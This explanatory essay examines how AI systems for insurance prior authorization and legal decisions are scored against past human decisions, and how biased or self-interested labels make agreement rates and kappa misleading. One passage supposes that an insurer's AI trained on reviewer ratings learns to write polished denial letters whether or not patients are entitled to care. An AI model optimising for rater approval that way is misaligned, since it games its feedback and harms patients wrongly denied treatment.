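# Evaluating AI decisions when the human decisions used as reference are themselves flawed

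## How AI decisions are scored against human decisions

Many insurers, banks, courts, employers and public agencies now use AI systems to help approve or refuse requests, such as those for a treatment, a loan, release before trial or a disability benefit. To test how well such a system decides, its developer often runs it on cases that people decided in the past and counts how often its decisions match theirs. This is convenient because the old decisions are already in a database, and it works if those decisions were right, but a system can also earn a high score by repeating past mistakes.

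US health insurers, for example, make many millions of such decisions a year through prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before paying for it. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, concede that prior authorization may be a "necessary evil". It wears doctors out and delays care, but it also keeps insurers from paying for redundant or ineffective treatment.

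### One request, from doctor to database

In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders a scan for a patient who probably has a stomach complaint or a strained muscle, because the doctor cannot rule out something that might kill the patient within the month. The doctor's staff check the patient's coverage, gather evidence from the medical record and send the insurer a packet of documents.

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of this work to test AI agents. They describe the insurer's side roughly as follows. Someone logs the request and looks up the plan's policy on scans. A nurse compares the file with the policy's criteria. If the nurse does not approve the request, it goes to a physician. The insurer may ask for more documents, and the ordering doctor may argue the case directly with a physician at the insurer (a "peer-to-peer" review). The insurer then issues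 its decision, and the patient or doctor can appeal a denial.

The reviewers see only diagnosis codes and the accompanying documents, not the patient, and this can change the decision. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) uses a hypothetical rule under which the insurer pays for imaging if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. When every diagnosis the patient might have is included, the risk is 5.57% and the rule approves the scan. But if the insurer's system receives probabilities only for the two diagnoses on the request, gastroesophageal disease and musculoskeletal pain, which together account for 70% of the probability, the dangerous diagnoses are left out and the scan can be denied.

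Suppose an insurer's physician denies a scan and nobody appeals. The insurer's database records some codes, some documents and the word "denied", but nothing that shows whether the denial was right. A few years later, a developer builds an AI to take over part of a nurse reviewer's job and uses the recorded decision as a reference answer. In training, the developer adjusts the system until it tends to reproduce the recorded answers. In testing, the system gets a point for each one it matches. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, published by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers' AI tools learn from historical claims outcomes and predict coverage decisions from past patterns.

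### Scoring against the truth, and against the label

The word "denied" in that row is a *human label*, a decision a human made on a past case that is used as the right answer when scoring an AI. A *reference standard* is whatever evaluators treat as the truth. They usually use human labels, but they can also use a panel's verdict, an appeal result or a later event. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases on which the AI's decision matches the human label.

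An evaluator would much rather compare the AI with the truth. Suppose, for a moment, that somebody knew for each of 1,000 requests whether the patient was really entitled to the treatment. The AI's decisions might then fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Patient entitled | Patient not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| **AI approves** | 855 correct approvals | 30 wrongful approvals |
| **AI denies** | 45 wrongful denials | 70 correct denials |
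| **Total** | 900 | 100 |

A *wrongful denial* is the denial of a case that should be approved under the rules, and a *wrongful approval* is the approval of a case that should be denied. If approval counts as the positive result, *sensitivity* is the share of entitled patients whom the AI approves, here 855 of 900, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without an entitlement whom it denies, here 70 of 100. The AI is right in 92.5% of all cases, but it approves 30% of the requests it should deny. It denies only 5% of entitled patients, but those 45 people make up 39% of its 115 denials, so a patient it denies has good reason to doubt the decision.

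High approval rates cause a further problem for the agreement rate. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many members of the public Medicare programme, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. A program that approved everything without opening a file would agree with that record about 93% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula, which appears for instance in *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes with EPPI-Reviewer* as a way to compare an AI with human readers of research papers, is

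kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two deciders would reach if each kept its own approval rate but ignored the other. For the program that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 93% and kappa is 0. For the table above, observed agreement is 92.5%, chance agreement is 80.8%, and kappa is 0.61. (A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.) Kappa removes the credit for luck and nothing else. If the human labels are wrong, it measures agreement with wrong labels.

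In practice, evaluators don't know who was actually entitled to approval, so they label the table's columns "human approved" and "human denied" instead. The names of the cells tend to stay the same even though their meaning has changed. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) gives a clear example from live use. The study scored the company's AI against the decisions of registered nurses on 7,166 real requests. The system can only approve a request or escalate it to a human, so the four cells were correct approval, false approval, correct escalation and unnecessary escalation. The AI's decisions differed from the nurses' in about 6% of cases. But a "false approval" means only that the AI approved a request the nurse escalated, and the nurse may have been wrong. Selvaraj and colleagues call the nurses' decisions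 an "operational reference standard" and acknowledge that it may contain variability or bias.

The study was meant to check fairness, and for that purpose the choice of reference matters more than the 6% suggests. Error rates were similar for women and men (5.8% and 6.3%), and also by age and by a rough proxy for income; the data on race were too sparse to tell. If the nurses had been harder on one group's requests and the AI had learned to be equally hard on them, the two would still agree equally often in both groups, and the test would find no problem. There is no sign that this happened at Anterior, but an error rate that treats the nurses' decisions as correct could not have detected it.

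Medical testing ran into the problem of flawed references long ago. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two kinds of comparison in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*: comparison with a reference standard, meaning a benchmark good enough to support claims of accuracy, and comparison with some other method. The type of comparison determines which measures a manufacturer may put on the label. An early FDA draft stated more bluntly that if a test has not been compared with the "true" diagnostic state, its label should make no claims about sensitivity or specificity and should report agreement instead. Under that rule, most of what vendors could report about a prior authorization AI from old decisions alone would be agreement with those decisions.

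### Entitled to it, or better off for it

So far "right" has meant that the patient was entitled to the treatment. People also call a decision right when it turns out well, and decisions are right in only one of these senses more often than one might expect.

A decision is *correct under the rules* if the governing law, contract or policy requires it on the facts of the case. Insurance decisions can be judged this way. Ziegler (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Denials* that a Medicare Advantage insurer has to determine whether care is "medically necessary", and if it is, Medicare coverage follows. An *outcome* is what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid, whether the defendant was back in custody a month later, or whether the patient recovered. Lenders mostly care about outcomes. No rule entitles an applicant to a loan in the way a policy entitles a patient to a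 scan, and a bank considers a loan good if the borrower repays it in full.

The patient with the 5.57% risk met the rule's threshold of 2% on the day of the request, so refusing any patient with that risk would have been a wrongful denial, whatever happened afterwards. About 94 out of 100 such patients will still be alive after 30 days with no cardiac arrest. Anyone who judged the insurer by outcomes would conclude that it could safely have refused those 94, even though they were all entitled to approval.

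Someone competent has to check the file against the policy to determine whether a denial was correct under the rules. Chen and colleagues built an answer key for this without using any insurer's past decisions. They began with the final state a case should reach, generated a patient record to match, and kept the case only if every expected step traced back to a cited section of policy. A person then worked through the case in a simulator, and at least one practising healthcare worker and five of the paper's authors reviewed the result. Because the patients are invented, an AI's score on these files may not carry over to real ones, which Selvaraj and colleagues say often run to hundreds of pages and arrive by fax.

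A lender can learn whether a loan was good by waiting to see if the borrower repays it, but a refused applicant has no repayments to check. Outcomes are also relevant to bail decisions, because the law requires the judge to make a forecast, but they don't fully settle whether the judge applied the law properly.

In insurance, outcomes are useful for judging the policy itself rather than how well it is applied. An insurer could apply its policy perfectly and still harm people because the policy is bad, and agreement with past reviewers would not reveal this. Bair has this kind of problem in mind in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, which asks that the evaluation of WISeR, a federal trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, include outcomes that matter to patients.

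### Three ways for a human label to be wrong

Human labels can be wrong because of random inconsistency, systematic bias or self-interest. Asking more people to label each case helps only with random inconsistency.

Random inconsistency is normal when people do hard work quickly. The same nurse might approve a file on Tuesday and escalate it on Friday. Some inconsistency remains even under good conditions. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems settle insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts independently reviewed a sample of generated cases without seeing the answers. Within each pair, the experts agreed on about 91% of judgments, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. These cases were written to have definite answers, so experts probably disagree more over a thick folder of scanned notes.

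Errors like these average out. Suppose three reviewers each get a random 10% of cases wrong, independently of one another. Their majority verdict is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong on the same case, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, plus 0.1³). With five reviewers, the figure drops below 1%. But if every reviewer misreads the same clause of the policy, and that clause decides 10% of cases, the majority verdict will be wrong in those cases however many reviewers there are. An error that goes in the same direction each time is called systematic bias, and it can come from a misreading, a habit of the profession or a prejudice about a group of patients.

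(Averaging helps only where several people judge the same case. It does not repair the totals in a database of single judgments. If reviewers reverse a random 5% of decisions in the 1,000 requests above, they turn away 45 of the 900 entitled patients and approve 5 of the 100 others, and the record shows 140 denials where there should be 100.)

A learning system is in a similar position to the panel. It learns from thousands of roughly similar cases, and it can learn little from errors that have no pattern. But when people consistently misread a clause, the system can't distinguish their misreading from a real rule.

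Self-interest also biases decisions in one direction, so averaging them doesn't remove it. An insurer that refuses a claim keeps the money, at least until somebody appeals. Lenert and colleagues point out that patients, insurers and doctors want different things from prior authorization, and that only appeals and sometimes lawsuits openly balance those interests. Hiring more reviewers on the same terms doesn't reduce this bias. Using reviewers with no stake in the result might, but it would do little about a bias that the whole profession shares. Lenert and colleagues propose training AI on the consensus of expert panels that include patient representatives. That would dilute the insurer's interest, but the labels would then reflect the panel's shared assumptions.

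### How far insurers have gone

The best count of AI use in the industry comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators work together. In late 2024 sixteen states required large health insurers to answer a questionnaire. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* puts 78 of the 93 companies, or 84%, down as users of AI in some part of the business. For prior authorization, 18 companies already had AI in production and 16 more expected to within a year. That year has since passed, so the true figure now is probably nearer to 34 companies than to 18. (The answers are not wholly consistent: on plans for individuals alone, 29 companies reported a production system that reviews requests for approval.)

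Few health insurers report using AI to deny requests. Among the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 said they were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 9 to review them for denial. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' memo on the results, shows a similar gap for small-group, large-group and student plans.

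Of the 84 insurers that answered, 69 said they document the accuracy of their models' results and 15 said they do not, which is a better record than their critics suggest. Humphreys mentions confusion matrices (tables like the one above) and sensitivity among the insurers' tests, and both require a set of answers treated as correct. One insurer told the regulators that it uses human corrections for this. It runs a daily audit of the models that classify documents and extract data from them, and if a human changes a value, "we assume the classification model was incorrect." When accuracy falls below a threshold, the company retrains the model. This is sensible for reading a date off a fax, but if the same procedure were applied to whether a patient needs surgery, it would train the model to decide as the reviewers already do.

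*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a January 2026 analysis in *Health Affairs* by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues at Stanford, warns that systems that learn from insurers' past decisions can entrench old errors by treating historical denials as "true" signals of what is appropriate. For example, some tools predict whether an appeal will succeed, and they may base the prediction on the insurer's past behavior. An insurer that has always upheld its denials then gets a forecast that appeals will fail, which gives it a reason to keep denying. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello said AI could "at least replicate a bad human system", since that system supplies its data.

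Mello and colleagues also state that a significant share of insurers fail to document accuracy, but "significant" is a strong word for 15 out of 84. Their figure of 37% of insurers using AI for prior authorization matches the survey only if it includes companies that were still a year away from using it. Neither point affects the argument about training data, which would hold even if every insurer documented its accuracy precisely.

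The same group sees real benefits. Most requests are approvable, so AI could approve the clear ones at once and leave reviewers more time for hard cases. Insurers cannot see patients' records directly and depend on summaries, often written by office staff without clinical training. AI could help those staff find the relevant facts and send complete requests, which would prevent some denials. It could also draft appeals, identify the denials most likely to be reversed on appeal, and reword insurers' explanations so patients can understand them. No one knows whether these benefits outweigh the harm. No study has compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without AI, according to a passage from the article quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. The passage counts a denial as wrongful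 if it was reversed on appeal, which leaves out mistaken denials that nobody contested.

Automatic approval can perpetuate wrongful denials, even though it looks like the safest of these uses because the system can only approve a request or escalate it to a human. If reviewers used to refuse a certain kind of scan without good grounds, a system that learned from their decisions will escalate those scans instead of approving them. The patient then waits longer, and the request goes to the same department that refused such scans before.

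## How bias and self-interest get into the human labels

Reviewers in a department may refuse scans without good grounds because they gain from saying no, measure the wrong thing, react to facts that shouldn't count, or go along with a computer's suggestion. The database records all of these refusals as "denied", but the remedies differ, so an evaluator needs some idea of which cause applies.

### When the decision-maker gains from one answer

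A Medicare Advantage insurer collects its premium whether or not a patient spends another week in a nursing home, so it keeps more money if it doesn't pay for that week. Its own staff decide whether to approve the week, and their decision becomes the human label.

The estates of two Medicare Advantage members filed *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth. It describes how an insurer's coverage decisions can go wrong, though everything in it is an allegation. One of the members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He spent a month in skilled nursing care while the bones healed, then began physical therapy. The insurer paid for his stay from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying more days were "not medically necessary". According to the estate, the therapist's notes still recorded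 weakness and reduced mobility, and the insurer did not review them. The family appealed, but the insurer rejected the appeal because Mr Lokken could feed himself and needed little help with grooming.

If the estate is right, the same company denied the claim and then upheld the denial, and it saved money by doing both. A developer looking for reliable labels would still be glad to have the case, because the insurer's records show a denial confirmed on review.

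The financial motive here is easier to establish than its effect. The plaintiffs say that the creator of naviHealth's algorithm meant it to save insurers money on care after a hospital stay, and that denials let UnitedHealth keep premiums without paying for the care it promised. Neither claim shows how many decisions the money changed, since an insurer with no financial stake would also end some stays, and some of those patients would object. Measuring the effect would require giving the same files to reviewers with and without a stake. Taking the treating side's word instead, as the plaintiffs largely do, doesn't solve the problem, because a nursing home that earns more from a longer stay has its own reason to recommend one.

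Self-interest can distort labels even when no money is involved. A judge who releases a defendant may take the blame if that person commits a crime, but hardly anyone hears about a jailed defendant who would have committed no crime if released. A judge who worries about blame will detain too many people, and an AI that learns from the judge's decisions will tend to do the same.

### When a convenient measure replaces the real one

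US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes of extra care. Billing databases record what a patient's care costs, but no database directly records how much care the patient needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients have worse access to care, so the system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

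Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give a general account of such substitutions. They write Y\* for the thing the decision-maker cares about, which nobody observes directly, and Y for the *proxy*, the recorded quantity that takes its place. Their examples come from several fields:

| What matters (Y\*) | What the data contain (Y) |
|---|---|
| Medical need | Cost of care |
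| Recidivism | Re-arrest |
| Creditworthiness | Loan default |
| Job performance | Supervisor's reviews |

Prior authorization would add a row, with the patient's entitlement under the policy on the left and the reviewer's decision on the right.

On this account, a developer of such a system takes two separate steps. The measurement step is deciding how Y will stand in for Y\*, and the prediction step is training a model to estimate Y from the recorded facts. The usual test on held-back cases can check only the prediction step, because Y\* isn't in the data, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't add it. Developers often take the measurement step without noticing, by treating Y as if it were Y\*.

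The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from Chouldechova and colleagues, exposes the hidden step by asking what would still worry us about a model that predicted Y perfectly. A perfect predictor of cost would still pass over sick Black patients. A perfect predictor of an insurer's past decisions would have a 100% agreement rate and would still have ended Mr Lokken's coverage on July 20.

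The framework lists five ways Y can mislead. Measurement error is the gap between Y and Y\*. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise only where the decision changes what happens next. In child protection, for example, if caseworkers step in with the families at greatest risk and their help works, the records will show little harm in those families. A tool that learns from the records will then underrate the risk in similar families who get no help. In prior authorization, only measurement error applies, at least when the standard is correctness under the rules, because whether a patient met the policy's criteria on the day of the request does not depend on what the nurse then decided.

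One of the repairs that Guerdan and colleagues catalogue uses human decisions to correct a doubtful proxy. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the experts' decision as correct wherever experts decide consistently, and use the recorded outcome everywhere else. This works well if the experts agree because they know something that the outcome data lack. But if they agree because they all work for the same insurer, the method relies most on their decisions where their bias is strongest.

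A missing measurement is sometimes recorded as a negative label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical datasets that count untested patients as healthy. In the paper's notation, the recorded label is y × t, where y is 1 if the patient is ill and t is 1 if a doctor ordered the test. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same heart disease, and doctors test 50 of the women and 80 of the men (invented numbers, though doctors do undertest women for heart disease). Even if the test never errs, the dataset labels only 50 of the women and 80 of the men as ill. A model trained on it may recommend fewer tests for women, which would widen the gap in the next dataset.

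Chang and Wiens propose keeping the test result for patients who were tested and replacing the label "healthy" with the model's own estimate for those who weren't. Their method then repeatedly revises those estimates, taking into account how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations, and on a sepsis task that combined real patient records with simulated testing decisions, it reduced the disparity between groups without making the model worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. However, the method needs some patients whose true condition is known, and an insurer's database has no equivalent because it contains only the reviewers' opinion of each request, however carefully they studied it.

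### When facts that should not count sway the decision

Ordinary case files rarely show why someone made a decision. In an experiment, researchers write the cases themselves, so they can change one fact and see whether the decisions change.

Spamann and Klöhn did this with 31 US federal judges. They adapted an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in which a military chief had supplied an army that went on to commit war crimes, and asked the judges whether to affirm his conviction. Half the judges received a precedent that favoured affirming it, and half received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 25 times. Some documents were too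 long for the model, so it worked from summaries of them.

When the precedent favoured affirming, about 40% of the judges affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction, and all of them affirmed the unsympathetic one's. GPT-4o affirmed in 100% and 96% of its runs, respectively. The 91 law students who took the same test also mostly followed the precedent, and the defendant had little influence on their decisions. None of the judges' written explanations mentions sympathy, so a developer could not find and remove such decisions from a dataset by reading the reasons. An insurer's recorded reasons for denial may likewise omit what influenced the decision.

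The size of the effect is very uncertain because the 31 judges were split across four versions, with only a handful in each. The judges also affirmed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal, which makes little sense. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, and as Posner and Saran point out, a judge could reasonably treat remorse as evidence of what the defendant intended. Still, researchers have found irrelevant influences other than sympathy. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which the order of the evidence affected how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases.

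A duller case is more useful for understanding agreement rates. Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges to decide only which state's law applied to a car accident in which a passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Judges assigned to Wyoming had a firm rule to follow, the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

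The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, which chose correctly in all 200 runs. Sympathy for either side made no significant difference this time. Instead, a reluctance to apply the cap seems to have influenced the judges. Kansas was the correct choice in 46% of their cases, but they chose it in 31%.

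Now suppose that an evaluator has only the judges' decisions and scores GPT-5 by how often it agrees with them. There are two possible answers and GPT-5 always gives the lawful one, so it matches a judge only when the judge followed the law. A program that never opened the file and always answered "Nebraska" would do better:

| | Follows the law | Agrees with the judges |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 52% |
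| **Always "Nebraska"** | 54% | 69% |

Using kappa doesn't fix the comparison. It is 0 for the program that always answers "Nebraska" and barely above 0 for GPT-5, so a system that made no mistakes scores about the same as one that guessed at random. Some of the other models that Posner and Saran tested, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, and an evaluator who scored by agreement would rate those models higher for it.

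These language models learned mostly from published text, not from an insurer's files or a court's docket, and published opinions contain the official reasons. When Posner and Saran prompted GPT-4o to decide as federal judges do, it still did not reproduce the judges' pattern. But a system trained directly on past decisions can learn the association between a sympathetic defendant and a reversal, even if no judge ever wrote it down.

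The judges may have been right, and Posner takes this possibility seriously. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students decide cases by strictly following the rules and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Legal realists have long argued that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and practical reasons, and that the law may be better for it. A cap that leaves a disfigured passenger with a third of her damages could give judges such a reason. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps as unconstitutional.

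This defence is much more convincing for South Dakota than for Wyoming. A standard gives the judge discretion, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota law always points to the state where both people live. The judges fell 17 percentage points short of the expected use of the cap under the standard, but only 8 under the rule. It's hard to describe the Wyoming shortfall as discretion, because the rule allows none. (It could still be justice, if one thinks judges should override unjust rules.)

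Insurance reviewers apply both rules and standards. A policy that covers a scan when the risk is above 2% is a rule, and a reviewer who denies a scan at 5% has made a mistake. "Medically necessary" is closer to a standard, and a reviewer who reads an unusual file generously may understand it better than an AI that applies the criteria literally. An evaluator therefore has to determine how much discretion the policy allows before treating a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI as an error by either.

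### When the AI has already influenced the label

Once a company starts using an AI, its staff often see the AI's recommendation before they decide, so their decisions are no longer independent evidence of whether the AI is right.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth describes an extreme case. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, projects how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* alleges that staff had a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the days projected, and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. If the target applied to each patient, an employee could meet it only by copying the projection, since 1% of a 20-day projection is less than five hours. Anyone who then compared nH Predict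 with the staff's decisions would find nearly perfect agreement, but would be measuring how closely the staff obeyed the target.

Reviewers can also drift towards an AI's recommendation when they have no target to meet. Suppose that nurses working alone would reach the same decision as an AI in 80% of cases. If the company shows them the AI's answer first, and they go along with it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the agreement rate rises to 90%, although neither the AI nor the nurses have got any better. Some of the changed decisions may be corrections, where the AI used a document that the nurse had missed, but the agreement rate also includes cases where the nurse was right and gave way.

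How often people defer to an AI will depend on the setting. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that courts risk relying uncritically on language models, and argue that interface design affects how judges use the models' output. One federal appellate judge asked an AI whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in writing, but other judges may not disclose their use. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity, and Posner expects them to rely on these tools increasingly, without always acknowledging it. A researcher who collects court decisions ten years from now may be unable to tell which ones an AI helped to write.

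Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decisions recorded before an AI is deployed, which come from humans alone, from later ones, which may mix human and AI judgment. An evaluator could use only the earlier decisions, but the policy may have changed since. Hiding the AI's recommendation from a random share of reviewers is cleaner, because the difference in agreement between the two groups shows how much the AI influenced the reviewers who saw it. Counting corrections, as the insurer with the daily audit does, has the further weakness that when a tired auditor leaves the model's value unchanged without checking it, the value still counts as confirmed.

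People also label AI output by rating it, and these ratings can be biased too. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions typical of contracts courses and rated answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers higher than those written by other law professors. Because the rating was blind, they can't have favoured the AI's answers just for coming from an AI. They may have preferred them because they were more correct, or because they read better (Posner finds AI-written legal opinions polished and hard to tell from human ones). These questions require judgment and have no single right answer, so the ratings alone cannot separate the two explanations. A developer who trains a system to earn such ratings will reinforce whichever quality the raters responded to.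 If that quality is fluency, an insurer's AI could learn to write denial letters that reviewers approve of whether or not the patient was entitled to the treatment.

### An answer key without past decisions

Like the simulator that Chen and colleagues built, *InsClaimBench* avoids all of this contamination because its answer key uses no past decisions. It covers car, property and health insurance claims. Claims experts, with help from language models, broke policy terms, insurance law and professional knowledge into small propositions that are either true or false of a given claim, for example, that the customer answered the insurer's questions truthfully. Experts also wrote the rules that use these propositions to determine whether to pay a claim and how much. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote evidence that made each proposition true or false and assembled it into 3,780 claim files.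 Because the facts of each file are fixed in advance, the developers can calculate the correct answer.

The scores therefore measure correctness under the rules. Six AI models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who checked a sample covering about a tenth of the case families, were right 97% of the time on whether to pay. The models really are worse than the experts on these files. If the same models had matched 80% of an insurer's past decisions, nobody could have told how many of the mismatches were the insurer's fault.

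Even with a sound answer key, a correct final decision is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest score for payout decisions, at 80.2%, but it judged every applicable rule correctly in only 14.7% of cases, compared with 92% for the experts. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of all cases had a correct payout decision but at least one wrong judgment about a rule. The models' answers about a claim were therefore often inconsistent, which an evaluator who compares only the final "approved" or "denied" would miss. This doesn't quite prove that the models reached the right decision by bad reasoning, because the researchers asked about the rules and the payout in separate requests.

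GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the files and took the test, which might have given it an advantage. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the files instead, each model's payout accuracy on each type of insurance changed by at most about 1.1 percentage points. A greater worry is that real files are messier than invented ones, which is also a concern with the invented patients in Chen and colleagues' simulator.

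The experts' 97% score also doesn't show that the rules are correct, because the experts who did the checking used the same written rules that the answer key was based on. If those rules contain a misreading that the whole profession shares, the experts would still have scored 97%.

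## What an agreement score shows when the reference is wrong

If an AI and a reviewer both deny a scan that the policy covers, the evaluator records a match. This is a *shared error*, a case that the AI and the human label get wrong in the same way. The usefulness of an agreement rate depends largely on how many of its matches are shared errors, and for yes-or-no decisions the relationship is exact.

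### Counting the matches

An AI and a reviewer can match because both are right or because both are wrong. (With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same.) To count the matches, start with all the cases, subtract those the AI gets wrong, and then subtract those the reviewer gets wrong. This subtracts each shared error twice even though it belongs in the count, so the shared errors have to go back in twice:

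agreement = 1 − (AI error rate) − (human error rate) + 2 × (share of cases both get wrong)

Suppose an insurer's reviewers are wrong in 20% of cases. A perfect AI disagrees with them in exactly those cases, so its agreement score is 80%. Another AI repeats half of the reviewers' errors and adds none of its own. It is wrong in 10% of cases and disagrees with the reviewers in the other 10% where they are wrong, so it scores 90%. An exact copy of the reviewers is wrong in 20% of cases and scores 100%.

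The agreement rate ranks the three AIs in the reverse of their true order, so an insurer that picked the highest scorer would get the worst one. The score would also mislead the copy's developer, because every mistake the developer fixed would lower it.

A worse AI doesn't always outscore a better one. An error the AI shares with the reviewers raises its agreement score by as much as an error on a case they got right lowers it. So the worse AI scores higher only if, compared with the better one, it makes more additional shared errors than additional errors on cases the reviewers got right.

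The formula also gives the gap between the agreement rate and the AI's true accuracy, which is twice the share of cases that the AI and the reviewers both get wrong, minus the reviewers' error rate. The agreement rate therefore overstates the AI's accuracy if it repeats more than half of the reviewers' errors, and understates it if the AI repeats fewer than half. For the AI that repeats exactly half, the 90% agreement rate matches its 90% accuracy only by coincidence.

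### When a good AI scores badly

If the AI's errors are instead independent of the reviewers' errors, the share of cases both get wrong is the product of the two error rates. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the resulting agreement as mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), where m and p are the accuracies of the two observers. Two observers who are each 95% accurate would therefore agree only 90.5% of the time.

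An AI that is 95% accurate, scored against reviewers who are 80% accurate, gets 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%, so it appears to get nearly a quarter of its cases wrong. Flawed references can also lower people's scores. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that unassisted readers scored 60.4% against a dataset's original labels and 78.4% against an independent radiologist standard, though on fewer cases. If the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, and the reviewers are right more often than not, agreement scores still rank AIs correctly, because a more accurate AI agrees with the reviewers more.

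It is plausible that the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors if the reviewers' errors are mostly slips and the AI learned its job from something other than their decisions, such as the text of the policy. Independence is much less plausible if the AI learned from those same reviewers, or if they saw its recommendation before deciding. Hard cases also produce shared errors without any copying, because a confusing file can mislead both the AI and the reviewers. An AI may also err mainly where reviewers do well, which pushes its score below what independent errors would produce. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) warns that linked errors can bias apparent performance in either direction.

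### Why kappa does not help

Cohen's kappa is commonly used to correct agreement rates that look too good because they include agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is the product of the program's and the human reference's approval rates, plus the product of their denial rates. A program that approves everything gets a kappa of 0, however high its agreement rate.

A high score can also overstate how well a capable model judges. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had AI models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of the answers given by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

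Kappa catches this kind of empty agreement, but it can't tell a shared error from a shared correct decision. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are entitled to treatment, and that reviewers wrongly deny 200 of them and make no other mistakes. The three AIs from before, and a program that approves everything, would score as follows:

| | Correct under the rules | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
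| **Perfect AI** | 100% | 80% | 0.41 |
| **Repeats half the reviewers' errors** | 90% | 90% | 0.74 |
| **Exact copy of the reviewers** | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| **Approves everything** | 90% | 70% | 0 |

Kappa ranks the first three in the same wrong order as the agreement rate. The program that approves everything is as accurate as the AI that repeats half of the errors, since each is wrong about 100 patients. But the program gets a kappa of 0 because its errors are wrongful approvals, which these reviewers never made.

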